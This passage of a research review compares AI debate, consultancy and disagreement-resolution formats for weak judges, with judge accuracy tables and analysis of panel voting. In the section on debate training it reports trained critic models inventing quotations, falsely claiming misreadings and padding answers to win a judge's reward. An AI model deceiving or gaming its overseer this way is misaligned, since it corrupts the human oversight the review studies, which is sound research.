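*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's account of the same research, adds mathematics problems. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 scores when they saw only the solution, the solution and one critique, or a full debate with rebuttals.

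| Judge and task | Solution only | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, mathematics | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
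| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Where debate helped, one critique provided nearly all of the benefit. Qwen3-4B had the largest loss, in mathematics, where the full debate lowered its score by five points and a single critique made no difference. Organisers who chose the full debate because it did not harm their stronger judges would have made this judge worse.

With gpt-oss-20B as the judge in mathematics, debate beat full consultancy by more than six points, but it did not beat showing the judge the solution alone. The proposer's one-sided defence had misled the judge, and the critic only offset that effect.

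Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges need a minimum level of capability. Where that minimum lies depends on how organisers measure capability. In programming, Qwen3.5-35B solved more problems than the other two judges and was the only one to gain much from debate, but it scored lowest of the three when it saw only the solution. Each judge assessed a different proposer's solutions, which may partly explain this. Organisers could therefore identify different people as the weaker judges depending on whether they test solving or judging ability.

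A judge can also score higher without contributing anything. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because the problems critics get wrong are harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view. The high rates of checking do not rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts. If several judges on a panel follow the same critic, their votes add little to the critic's own view.

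### Letting the advisers agree first

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives the judge much less to do. Two AI advisers, both stronger than the judge, start with different answers, one of them correct, to a difficult multiple-choice question. In each turn they look for the crux, the specific claim their disagreement depends on, and each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then chooses an answer. In the debates used for comparison, the advisers must defend their original answers throughout.

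Judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate, across two pairs of advisers and 620 questions. The researchers compared three levels of judge for one pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Disagreement resolution did better than debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger levels. Taken at face value, these results favor giving weaker judges a different format from stronger ones.

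The study's own analysis shows why weaker judges did better. Let T be the share of questions on which the advisers agree on the right answer, D the share on which they still disagree at the end, and q the judge's chance of settling a disagreement correctly. If the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, then

accuracy ≈ T + D · q.

In debate the advisers never agree, so D is 100% and accuracy depends entirely on q. In disagreement resolution, D was at most 4%. Improving a judge from q = 0.5 to q = 0.9 would therefore add 40 percentage points of accuracy in debate but at most 1.6 in disagreement resolution.

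The weak judge gets better results when it has less influence. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 63.9% of the time after debates between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, was right 50.0% of the time. With disagreement resolution, they scored 67.5% and 65.9%. The gap narrowed because the two judges nearly always approved the same answers. GPT-4o-mini accepted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both advisers settled on a wrong answer, the judge usually approved that too.

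The ranking of the judges is also open to doubt, because the researchers ranked them within each set of questions by how well they did alone. Working alone on the science questions, Gemma-3-4B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini (26.2% against 24.6%), but it scored far lower after debate, so the judge ranked "weakest" need not be the worst at judging. The protocol also did not fully use what the advisers knew. Always siding with the more accurate adviser in each pair would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, although a judge would not know in advance which adviser that was.

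A theorem in the study states that disagreement resolution beats debate for sufficiently weak judges, provided the advisers' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. The proof shows that the advisers agree on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared gap between an adviser's stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). When β is 0.125 or more, this lower bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing. The advisers' reported scores on this measure average about 0.25 across all their moves, so the evidence for disagreement resolution has to come from the experiments.

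### A rebuttal for a weakened judge

In all of these experiments, the debaters were ordinary models following instructions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, studies debaters trained on the judge's verdicts. In debates about mathematics problems, one model learned both to write solutions as the generator and to attack them as the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. At the start, the judge was about as good at the problems as the debaters, but they soon overtook it.

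The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Comparing the same judge with and without these restrictions is close to comparing stronger and weaker judges in one protocol. However, the weakened judge resembles a person in a hurry more than a person with poor judgement.

The weakened judge's verdicts were most accurate when the generator could answer the critique, less accurate when the critique ended the debate, and least accurate when there was no critic. The generator's accuracy after training followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a generator almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. The weakened judge's verdicts were still less accurate than the standard judge's, so the rebuttal only partly compensated for the handicap.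 In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage.

The transcripts suggest why the weakened judge needed the extra turn. The critic had learned to make up quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the generator had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. When the generator could reply, it used capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

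The researchers also had to limit how much the critic wrote. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. Irving and Askell had asked whether restricting debaters could make debates easier to judge, and here it did. But a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake, and a weak judge may need that explanation most.

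### Why the studies disagree about extra rounds

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. In the code and logic experiments, for the pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. But Google DeepMind's weakened judge did benefit from a rebuttal.

The strength of the judge partly explains why rebuttals helped some judges and not others. Rebuttals helped the weakened Gemini judge, but Google DeepMind's standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, which agrees with the other studies. However, Qwen3-4B was also a weak judge, and rebuttals hurt it. The type of task does not explain the difference between the two weak judges, since both results came from mathematics.

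Training most likely explains the remaining difference. The untrained critics could agree with the proposer, and they usually erred by accepting a wrong solution rather than inventing an objection, so an honest proposer had few false objections to answer. The trained critic received a higher reward whenever the generator lost, so it learned to make false objections. A judge that could not check these objections could learn the truth only from a reply.

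The extra rounds also differed in form. In the code and logic experiments, both sides spoke again at the same time, whereas in the Google DeepMind work only the generator replied, after reading the critique. An extra speech may also add little new material. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a consultant trained to persuade a judge grew more repetitive, until most of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

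The result with trained debaters is more relevant to debate as a training method, but it comes from one judge model and one kind of problem. Researchers could settle the matter by testing trained and untrained debaters with the same strong and weak judges, with and without a rebuttal.

### One format for everyone, or one for each judge

Giving each judge the format that suits them can, in principle, improve both accuracy and participation. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the two stronger judges read the long debate and are right 90% and 82% of the time, while the weakest reads the short one and is right 70% of the time. Any two can then outvote the third, and the panel is right 91% of the time. The panel is more accurate than when all three read the long debate, where one judge decided everything, or when all three read the short one, where each had influence.

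To do this, the organisers have to know which format suits which judge. Suppose a judge is right about 60% of the time and another format would add 6.3 points, the gain the weakest judges got from disagreement resolution. With fifty test debates in each format, the standard error of the difference is about ten points, so chance could easily hide the gain or reverse it. Reducing the standard error to half the gain would take nearly 500 debates in each format. Organisers could more realistically choose formats for groups of similar judges, but a judge unlike the rest of the group might then get the wrong one.

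Verdicts from different formats are also hard to compare, because a format can change how readily a judge accepts a solution. Claude Opus 4.5 assessed a set of logic solutions after consultancy, and 60.8% of those solutions were correct. A judge who accepted them all without checking would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post objected that macro-F1 can favour debate, since it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts nine tenths at random scores about 0.40.

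The researchers replied with a different measure, Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect ones it accepts. A judge that guesses at random scores zero on average, however often it accepts. On this measure, debate still beat consultancy in the five pairings, out of eight, where they had claimed an improvement. Organisers who compare formats could use the same measure.

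A judge's voting weight should also depend on the format. On the science questions, Gemma-3-4B would have a log-odds weight of zero after debate and about 0.66 after disagreement resolution. But the second weight would reflect the advisers' accuracy rather than the judge's, since the judge almost always repeats their conclusion.

A staged debate would avoid some of these problems. Every judge would read the answer and one critique and record a verdict, then read a rebuttal and record another. Organisers could use debates with known answers to see which groups of judges the rebuttal helps, then count each group's verdict from the stage at which that group is more accurate. Judges may be reluctant to change a verdict they have recorded, so some of them should see the whole debate before giving any verdict.
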